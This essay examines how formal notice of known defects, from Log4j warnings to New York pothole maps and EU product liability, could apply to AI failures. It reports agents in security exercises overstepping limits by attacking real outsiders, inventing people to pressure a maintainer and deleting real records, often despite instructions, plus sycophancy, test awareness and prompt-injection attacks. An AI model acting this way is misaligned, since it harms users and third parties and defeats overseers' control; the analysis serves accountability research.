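On January 4, 2022, the FTC warned companies that leaving the Log4j flaw in place could break the law. Kelley Drye's *FTC Advises Companies to Remediate Log4j Vulnerability* called the warning unusual. Bracewell (2022), another law firm, reported that the agency relied on existing laws, including the FTC Act, and said these laws give companies "a duty to take reasonable steps to mitigate known software vulnerabilities".

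Whether a company acted reasonably depends on what it could have known and done. In November 2021, a company that ran Log4j could hardly have been careless about a flaw that was not yet public. By January 2022, the flaw had a name, attackers were using it, CISA had published guidance on finding it, and companies could apply patches or workarounds. Doing nothing was then much harder to defend, even though the law had not changed.

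To reinforce its warning, the FTC (2022) cited Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had failed to patch a known flaw and exposed the personal information of 147 million people. Equifax agreed to pay $700 million to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and all fifty states. The precedent was weaker than that sum suggests. Equifax settled in 2019, before the Supreme Court's *AMG Capital* ruling took away the FTC's easiest way of recovering money. The warning also did not expose anyone to penalty-offense fines, because those require a predicate order and a settlement can't serve as one.

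It is unclear whether the FTC ever brought a case over Log4j. Complaints about data breaches often list several security failures together, so it would be hard to tell how much the FTC's warning had contributed to a case. The warning was legally useful mainly as evidence. It named no companies, so it did not prove that any particular company actually knew about the flaw, but it strengthened the argument that any company holding consumer data should have known.

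Deadlines for federal agencies could affect private companies in the same way. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes CISA's new timelines as "bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule every organization should follow.

### What a fault list needs

The airworthiness directive, the catalog and the Log4j warning differ greatly in legal force, but all three depended on the same four things.

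| Requirement | Airbus directive | CISA's catalog | Log4j warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable name for the fault | Computer type and software version | CVE identifier | CVE-2021-44228 |
| A test for its presence | Check which unit is installed | Check the software version or scan the system | CISA's guidance on finding the component |
| A remedy that exists | Replace or modify the computer | Patch or other mitigation | Patches and workarounds |
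| An owner of the list | FAA, following EASA | CISA | CISA for the technical facts, the FTC for the law |

A stable name for a fault prevents arguments about whether two incidents involve the same one. An airline can't have that argument about a computer running L104, but FTC commissioners disagreed in the Lyft case about whether an advertisement for drivers repeated a practice from 1971.

The product's owner and the regulator need a test that gives them both the same answer. A version number usually shows whether a product has the fault. The privacy experiment gave website owners a link to a tool for checking their own sites. Log4j was harder to check for because it often came inside other companies' products, so a business could run it without knowing. A tendency such as sycophancy comes in degrees, so a test for it would need an agreed threshold.

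A deadline is of little use if nobody knows how to fix the fault, but software flaws usually have a patch by the time they are listed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared the date of the first recorded patch with that of the first recorded evidence of exploitation, which was usually a catalog listing. The order was clear for 366 flaws, and the patch came first for 307 of them, typically by about six months. For the other 59, the patch usually followed within about a week. When there is no repair, a regulator can still require people to stop using the product, as the FAA does when it grounds an airplane. Federal agencies have the milder option of taking a system off the internet, which can change its deadline, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

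The owner of a list has to investigate reports, keep entries accurate and decide what to leave out. It also needs authority over whoever can make the repair. The FAA's directive and CISA's catalog both place the duty to repair on a product's users, who depend on the manufacturer for the fix. Goldstein and colleagues concede that the catalog is a clear example of the security burden falling on customers. This works when customers can install a patch, but users cannot repair a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, so a similar list for AI would have to bind the developer.

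## Notice in negligence and product liability

CISA cannot make a private company fix a fault, but a person hurt by that fault can sue the company under tort law, the largely state-made law on compensation for wrongful harm. A notice from a regulator can help prove what the company knew or should have known, and so can a customer's complaint or a paper by university researchers.

Constructive knowledge is enough for most tort claims, so a developer may be liable for a danger that nobody at the company noticed. Actual knowledge matters most when the injured person asks for punitive damages. New York City's law on broken sidewalks is an unusual exception because it requires written notice, and trial lawyers responded by producing that notice in bulk.

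### What a developer should have known

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. A harm is foreseeable if a careful person would have foreseen it, even if the defendant did not.

Courts hold manufacturers to a higher standard of knowledge. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), Clarence Borel had installed insulation for 33 years and developed asbestosis and a fatal cancer. A federal appeals court held the makers of the asbestos products to the knowledge of an expert in their field. They had to test their products and keep up with scientific discoveries, and the court presumed that they knew of those discoveries. Under the same standard, an AI developer could hardly claim to be unaware of a widely cited paper on sycophancy.

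In California, where many of the leading developers are based, a maker must warn of risks that were knowable from the "generally recognized and prevailing" scientific knowledge of the time, as the state's highest court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991). A failure that several laboratories have reproduced would probably meet that standard, while one preprint about a strange response probably wouldn't. An official notice would be good evidence that experts had accepted the finding.

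Makers aren't negligent just because they could foresee a harm, as every knife maker can foresee cuts. Courts also ask what a reasonable company would have done, which depends partly on whether a fix exists and what it costs. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that courts can follow or reject, generally requires a person who claims a product's design is defective to show a reasonable safer alternative. Steenson (1998) notes in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* that Minnesota does not make a feasible alternative part of the injured person's basic case. This difference could be important for AI because developers can often truthfully say that nobody knows how to eliminate sycophancy.

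A failure to warn would be harder to explain, since a developer can warn users about a problem it cannot repair. Chatbots commonly carry a general disclaimer that they make mistakes. That may be adequate for a wrong date, but it gives users very little warning of a chatbot's tendency to endorse a plan to stop taking medicine. Once the developer knows about that tendency, relying on the disclaimer looks much less reasonable.

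### Dangers discovered after release

Section 10 of the Restatement covers dangers that come to light after a sale. The seller must warn if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows or reasonably should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
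3. The seller can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) reports that many states now recognize some version of this duty. Others have left the question open, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire once had to ask the parties before a trial whether that state would recognize it. In New Jersey, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, the duty applies whenever the seller learned of a danger, or could have, unless the danger is obvious to users.

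Constructive knowledge is therefore enough under the text of section 10. The commentary limits this, because constantly monitoring every product in use would be too burdensome for most sellers. In practice, the duty usually begins when somebody brings the seller new information, and a seller with good reason to suspect a serious risk may have to investigate. A notice is therefore more useful here than in an ordinary negligence claim.

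A toaster maker may not know who owns its toasters, but a chatbot developer usually has its users' email addresses and can put a warning on their screens, so it would easily meet the second and third conditions. A developer that has released a model for download often can't reach its users in either way. For a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, a court might not need to apply section 10, because the developer arguably supplies the product anew each time somebody opens it.

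The duty does not require a manufacturer to contact past customers whenever it invents a safer version, or generally to recall what it has sold. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. A researcher's letter may thus oblige a company to warn its existing customers, but a duty to recall would require a government order.

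### Earlier incidents and punitive damages

Lawyers often use earlier incidents to show that a company had notice. The incidents must be substantially similar to the one in the lawsuit. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a case about an engine failure, a federal appeals court explained that judges require less similarity when the earlier incidents serve only to show awareness of a possible defect than when they are meant to prove that the product is dangerous. An incident after the injury can't show that the company had notice beforehand.

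Suppose a user complains in March that a chatbot praised a plan to stop taking lithium. In June the developer's newer model praises another user's plan to stop taking insulin, and that user is hospitalized. The developer would argue that the model and the drug were different, and the injured user would reply that the failure mode was the same. The injured user has the better argument on the question of notice, because the March complaint gave the developer a reason to test for this kind of response.

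Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, the injured person must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than ordinary damages require. Malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. For a corporate defendant, the knowledge or misconduct must be that of an officer, director or managing agent.

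Ford's own crash tests revealed that the Pinto's fuel system was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, but managers put off cheap improvements. A jury awarded a badly burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

Even when a letter about a danger has reached an AI company's chief executive, the company's response matters. A developer that investigated, warned users and tried a fix that failed is in a much better legal position than one that did nothing about the letter.

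| Claim or evidence | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Constructive knowledge is enough |
| Failure to warn at the time of sale | Constructive knowledge is generally enough |
| Failure to warn after sale, under section 10 | Constructive knowledge is enough, but new information usually triggers the duty |
| Similar earlier incidents | No separate requirement; they can help prove either kind |
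| Punitive damages for conscious disregard | Actual awareness of the danger |

### The lawyers who mapped New York's potholes

People who tripped on a New York City sidewalk could once rely on constructive notice. According to a newspaper article reposted on the blog Queens Crap (2008), they only had to show, usually through witnesses, that a crack had been there long enough for the city to fix it. The Pothole Law of 1979 then allowed injured people to sue only if the city had received written notice of the defect and failed to repair it within 15 days, or if the city's own negligence had created the defect.

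People rarely write to the city about a sidewalk crack before they trip on it. The New York State Trial Lawyers Association therefore founded what became the Big Apple Pothole and Sidewalk Protection Corporation, which sent workers out to mark street defects on maps and filed the maps with the city. The transportation department tried to refuse the maps, citing administrative convenience, but in 1981 a court ordered it to accept them. According to Reardon and McGarry (2009), in *Preemption, Pothole Law Notice and Double Jeopardy*, the company reportedly produced more than 5,000 maps a year, showing over 700,000 defects.

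The plan helped people who wanted to sue but did much less to get sidewalks repaired. In the early 2000s the city's top lawyer, Michael Cardozo, told the city council that New York was paying more than $60 million a year in sidewalk cases, according to The Cooperator's *City Sidewalks, Busy Sidewalks*. The city was spending only about $12.5 million a year on repairs, and fixing everything would have cost almost $3 billion, which would have taken more than two centuries at that rate.

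Cardozo complained that the "squiggles" on the maps did not show a defect's exact location or severity. People filed about 2,600 sidewalk claims a year, fewer than one for every 250 defects on the maps, so even a city that wanted to fix the worst places first would have had little information to identify them. The lawyers' association blamed the city alone, and its president argued in Gotham Gazette's *Damage Control* that the way to reduce lawsuits was to prevent the wrong from occurring.

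Courts accepted the maps but read them strictly. In *Katz v. City of New York* (1995), a woman had fallen on Second Avenue in February 1988. A map from June 1986 showed a defect there, but one from November 1987 did not. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that only the latest map counted, and she lost even though the city had no record of repairing the spot.

Big Apple began stamping its maps with a statement that they did not supersede earlier notices. This did not help in *Carvajal v City of New York* (2005), decided by the New York Supreme Court, Kings County, a trial court. The judge reasoned that the city could trust the latest map if Big Apple did, and that if Big Apple did not, there was no reason to trust the older ones.

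In *D'Onofrio v City of New York* (2008), the New York Court of Appeals decided two cases in which juries had found that the maps gave sufficient notice. Pasquale D'Onofrio fell where a grating moved underfoot and the cement around it was broken. The map marked the spot with a straight line, the symbol for a raised or uneven sidewalk, but the judges found no evidence that such a defect had caused his fall. In the other case, Ida Shaperonovitch tripped on a raised sidewalk, but the map bore a mark that was not in its legend and that people variously described as a badly drawn X, a Hebrew letter or a pitchfork without its handle.

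Both lost, 5–2. The dissenters thought that each symbol stood for a broad category of hazards, and that a jury should decide whether the actual defect fell within it. The majority's strict approach is still applied by the New York Appellate Division, Second Department. In *Cohen v City of New York* (2026), a woman who had fallen in a crosswalk pothole lost because the relevant map showed a defect in a different location.

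The city proposed more detailed notices, but the council did not adopt the proposal. Instead, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 49* (2003) made owners responsible for keeping the sidewalks next to their property reasonably safe, which shifted much of the liability to the people who could fix them.

A later case, *Calabrese v City of Albany* (2024), concerned a city's own reporting channel. Albany encouraged residents to report potholes through an online system called SeeClickFix but made them agree that a report was not valid legal notice. An injured motorcyclist sued, and the New York Court of Appeals held that typed reports could still count as written notice. Albany then stopped using the system, according to Construction Equipment Guide (2024). Bay News 9's *Dozens of N.Y. localities eye stricter liability laws* (2025) reported that many other local governments were considering changes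 to their notice laws.

Researchers could similarly test chatbots systematically and send each AI developer thousands of failures, and the pothole cases suggest that a court would not reject the reports because of who paid for them. But undifferentiated reports would not show the developer which failures to fix first. Each report would also need to describe the failure precisely, and an updated list would need to repeat every old failure that remained. However, New York's judges were applying a special statute that protects the city. In an ordinary negligence case, even an imprecise report might help show what a developer should have known.

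### The EU Product Liability Directive

European product liability law makes the manufacturer's knowledge much less important. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) explains that Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products regardless of fault. The directive expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, while the 1985 rules it replaces still cover older products.

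A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The factors courts must consider include a product's ability to keep learning and any safety intervention by an authority. An official warning about a chatbot could therefore be evidence of the defect itself.

The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect undiscoverable. Its own engineers' knowledge is irrelevant. Under the old directive, the European Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the rest of the industry had ignored it. An adviser to the court said a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to read research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. A failure mode described in English on a public website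 is far easier to find.

Developers may reply that they knew chatbots invent facts but could not have predicted the particular falsehood that hurt somebody. A similar argument failed in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for much of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defense was no longer available once the risk was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took much the same view in a 1995 case about an exploding bottle of mineral water. If other courts agree, publishing a failure mode could defeat the defense even when nobody can predict the next instance.

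The new directive also extends the period during which the defect must have been undiscoverable. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, for example through software updates, that period lasts as long as the control does. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers could lose the defense because of a paper published a year after launch.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defense, so a manufacturer there is liable even for a defect that nobody could have found. Hungary limits the defense for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. Courts throughout the EU will also be able to order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form, which may include internal safety tests.

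Bad advice from a chatbot is less certain to count as a product defect. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, a reader had followed a printed health tip that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The European Court of Justice held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise does not treat information as a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is only information, while an injured user would argue that the defect lies in the software that produced it.

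All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, and many are likely to be late. In August 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and seven had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and the law takes effect on December 9. Other countries may also have finished since August.

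Delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until their country implements the directive, they must rely on existing national law, which judges have to interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Knowledge in the chatbot cases

Besides the lawsuits by state governments, families and users in the United States have brought a growing number of their own against AI developers. Most of their claims about what the developers knew have not been proven.

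Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters in the company's chatbot app. Garcia alleged that the company knew the app was dangerous for children. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked, alleging that people there had already recognized the risks of the underlying technology.

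In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also found that Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google had actual knowledge. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling established only that the claims could go forward.

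Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms. The settlement left undecided what either company knew.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, stood accused of embezzlement. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT could invent facts, but the judge held that this was far from knowing that the statement about Walters was probably false. OpenAI's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors also counted in its favor. The knowledge requirement in defamation is unusually demanding, and the journalist had not believed the story. Still, the case shows that proving a developer knew of a general failure mode does not always prove that it knew about a specific output.

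*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, raises the question of knowledge more directly. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide that April. His parents allege that OpenAI's own monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. If that is right, a court may have to decide whether a company knows what its software has detected if no employee has read it. The answer could matter a great deal for punitive damages but may matter little for negligence, since a jury could find that a reasonable company would have acted on the flags.

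OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in ways the company could not have foreseen, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Garcia's lawsuit bears on foreseeability because it had made news around the world about six months before Adam's death. It concerned another company's chatbot, but a developer held to the standard in *Borel* would be expected to follow such news.

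The lawsuits themselves now give OpenAI notice of what people say its product does. In *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, Carroll (2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT designed for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

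A complaint is weaker notice than a documented test, because it gives one side's account of one person's conversations, and the developer may dispute both what happened and why. But it gives the developer a reason to investigate. If another user suffers the same kind of harm a year later, the developer will find it difficult to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

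## Which AI failure modes are documented well enough to notify

A notice about a failure mode needs evidence that the same failure keeps happening, whereas a lawsuit may describe only what one person says went wrong. Researchers now have such evidence for several AI failures. In 2026, for example, a team led from Stanford University measured how often different chatbots encouraged delusional thinking when replying to real users' messages, and found rates from 11% to 70%. Other failures are just as well known, but it is harder to tie them to a particular product or to say what the developer should do.

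### Five requirements

No statute says what an adequate notice of fact about an AI system must contain. A workable test has five parts:

1. The notice names the failure precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a given reply is an example.
2. Somebody other than the author can reproduce it.
3. Evidence ties it to a harm.
4. The notice identifies the product, including the version and how people reach it.
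5. Some feasible mitigation exists, even if it is only partial.

Entries in the official lists of software and aircraft faults need only a stable name, a test and a remedy, because the harm from a fault such as a hacked server is obvious. The harm from a flattering chatbot is less obvious, so the notice has to state it. The fifth requirement, a remedy, is the easiest to meet, since a warning to users or a return to an older version would satisfy it.

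### Sycophancy and delusions

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that agree with them. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable failure mode for this reason.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in all 2,000, but the models on average said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

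The same researchers had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, which gives developers a commercial reason not to fix the sycophancy.

Delusions can do far more harm than an unrepaired quarrel, but the evidence about what causes them is weaker. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the chat records of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. They gave a model up to 20 messages from a real conversation, had it answer the user's latest message, and had another model score the answer for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or telling users that their ideas have grand significance.

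On delusional behavior, gpt-5.4-mini scored 11%, gpt-5.4 16%, gpt-4o 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64% and one version of Grok 70%. The chatbots in the original conversations had scored 86%, but the researchers had picked those passages because they contained the behavior, so almost any rerun would score lower. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Tests that use only short conversations will therefore understate how often chatbots fail in long ones.

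The study shows that models behave this way but doesn't show that the behavior made anybody ill. It also covers only eighteen people, all of whom had already come to harm. Still, it would give a developer good reason to look at its own records, which cover millions of users.

Mitigation is possible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users too much. The gap between models is also evidence, because a developer whose chatbot scores 64% would struggle to argue that nobody knows how to do better when other chatbots already do.

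### False statements about real people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for 21 years, and it got his home town right. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf in March 2025.

In OpenAI's own tests, o3, released in April 2025, invented answers to 33% of questions about individuals. The smaller o4-mini did so 48% of the time, and the earlier o1 did so 16% of the time. These rates don't show how often a falsehood would damage someone, because the test counts a wrong birthday the same as a false accusation of murder. The models also had to answer from memory. Letting a chatbot look people up on the web helps, but it can still misread a page.

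Reproducing a particular falsehood is harder than measuring the rate of falsehoods, because the same question may produce a different answer tomorrow. After the Walters ruling, a developer's general knowledge of the failure may not be enough to make it liable, so a notice works best when it covers false statements about one person. If Holmen writes to OpenAI and quotes the sentence about the murders, the company knows about that sentence and can block it.

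### Hidden instructions

An AI agent that reads email or web pages may come across text written to command it, such as an instruction to forward the user's files, hidden in white text on a white background. Models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described how a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. It has a CVE number, as do the entries in the US catalog of exploited software flaws. Two months later Anthropic reported that attacks against an agent that operates a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In November Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model on a different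 test, and said this was still a meaningful risk.

AI agents can also write such instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that, during a test in July 2026, tried to plant some where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and obey them.

This failure meets the test fairly easily. Attackers can steal data with it, testers can repeat an attack as often as they like, and security teams already have channels for reporting it. The remedy is the weak point, because Microsoft was able to close one route into Copilot but nobody has closed them all.

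### Sexual images without consent

In January 2026 users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. xAI, which makes Grok, announced it had blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, in many cases telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of their first 55 requests. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

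This is the easiest of the five cases to notify. The image itself is the harm, so there is no need to prove that it caused some further harm, and the rivals' refusals show that a remedy exists.

Possessing or submitting sexual images of children as evidence may be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI failures and found that few offered guidance on this. A notice would have to describe the requests and outputs in words and leave the images with an authority that can lawfully hold them.

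### Agents acting on outside systems

AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

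In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four more incidents, all in exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude models broke into real systems, and one deleted records belonging to a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's.

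When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures, since the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the exercises with altered evidence, it instead blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. A notice based on the July account would have called for fixes to the company's network settings but not to the model.

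Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the AISI incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to show that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise, then resumed the exercise in a simulation. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When explicitly instructed not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

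They also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% or fewer.

The failure has a name and a test, and the break-ins were real. The fourth requirement is harder to meet, because both organizations had switched off safeguards that come with the models on sale, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) argues that it matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised. For now, a notice would most naturally go to the developers and the organizations that test models for them. They can partly remedy the problem by cutting test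 systems off from the internet.

| Failure mode | Measured rate | Tie to harm | Product on sale? | Mitigation | Ready to notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and delusions | 11% to 70% of replies in selected conversations | Experiments for quarrels, case histories for delusions | Yes | Partial | Yes, for one narrow behavior at a time |
| False statements about real people | 33% and 48% for two 2025 models, trivial errors included | Clear in individual cases | Yes | Partial | Yes, for a specific statement |
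| Hidden instructions | 23.6% of attacks, 11.2% with safeguards | Clear | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Sexual images without consent | 45 of 55 requests to Grok | The image is the harm | Yes | Rivals refused | Yes |
| Agents acting on outside systems | 0% to 60% of simulated runs | Real break-ins | Not in the tested form | Partial | Yes, to developers and testers |

### Measuring a failure that comes and goes

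A chatbot fails in only some conversations, so a notice about a failure mode needs a threshold rate, and the test has to be large enough to show whether the model exceeds it. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 10%. In a test of 100 conversations, a model with a true failure rate of 10% would usually score between 4% and 16%, so a score of 13% is weak evidence that the model exceeds the limit. With 1,000 conversations, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%.

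Automated scoring adds errors of its own. In *DelusionEval*, it was about 78% accurate against human judgment. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of good answers, a flawless model appears to fail 5% of the time, which is enough to exceed a 4% threshold. People therefore need to check a sample by hand. A simple pass-or-fail score can also understate failures. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, reports that 1,658 responses, nearly 19% of the total, passed overall but scored high for sycophancy.

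Models also change every few weeks, and not always for the better. In AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's separate report on Astra, also records a higher rate than for its predecessors. Software engineers use regression tests, a fixed set of checks repeated on every new version, to catch old faults that have come back. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released the update it withdrew in April 2025. Anthropic has added tests aimed at its 2026 incidents to its pre-release tests.

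One weakness of a fixed test is that a model may recognize it. Newer Claude models did very well in AISI's scenarios, but they often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment (whether they behave as intended), though Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra presents a different problem, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The researchers still advise treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence.

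Two tests of the same failure can also produce very different rates. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders in at most 1% of AISI's runs. In Anthropic's replication, which the models could solve only by going out of bounds, both took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. Neither figure is wrong, but a notice that gave a rate without describing the test would be nearly meaningless, and the developer could answer it with results from a different test.

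A fix may lower the rate of a failure without eliminating it, as with the safeguards that halved the success of hidden instructions. A threshold handles this reasonably well because a developer can meet it by lowering the rate enough. It should come with a check for side effects, since a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had the lowest sycophancy score in *DelusionEval*, at 9.9%, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for gpt-5.4.

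Finally, a behavior that does harm in one setting can be harmless in another, so the definition of a failure has to include the setting. Praise does no damage when somebody shows a chatbot a birthday poem, and an agent in a properly sealed exercise may be supposed to break into a computer. "Flatters users" is too broad to test, but two people can score "agrees with a plan to stop prescribed medicine and does not suggest asking a doctor" in the same way.

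### Who documents failures now

Developers describe many failures themselves in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. These are the strongest legal evidence of knowledge, since a company can't deny having read its own report. Anthropic writes that it had described milder forms of both failures behind its 2026 incidents in earlier system cards. But the developer chooses the tests, and Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

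Government institutes can get more access to AI models than most outsiders. AISI tests models with their safeguards off and reads their full reasoning, which developers normally keep private. But it is a research organization inside a British government department and can't fine anyone.

Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of past harm. They are useful for the third requirement but nearly useless for the second, because nobody knows how many conversations went well. Academic researchers can supply the rates and have less reason than a developer to make the product look good, but they are limited to the data they can get. Moore and colleagues hope that organizations with more transcripts, namely the developers, will apply their method.

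### Standard flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and many colleagues, proposed adopting practices from software security. Outside researchers would file standard reports that identify the system and version, explain how to reproduce the flaw and estimate how serious and widespread it is. Developers would run programs to receive reports about all kinds of flaws, with legal protection for people who test in good faith. A shared channel would pass each report to every developer whose product might have the same flaw.

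Longpre and colleagues have since built a version of this, called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts. Their survey of 12 existing systems shows why a common form was needed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need the model, version, access channel and user's location to fix a problem, but of these, most forms asked only for the model's name. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both.

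A FLARE-AI report has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The reporter can then send the report to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

Every recipient of a FLARE-AI report gets the same detailed description, which helps prove what each company knew. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so a reporter who may later need that proof should keep a copy and evidence of delivery. Nobody checks a report before it is sent, so a notice from an official who has reproduced the failure will be harder to ignore.

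### A notice about sycophancy

State attorneys general have written to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. The notice below is narrower than a general complaint about flattery. Its company, product and figures are invented.

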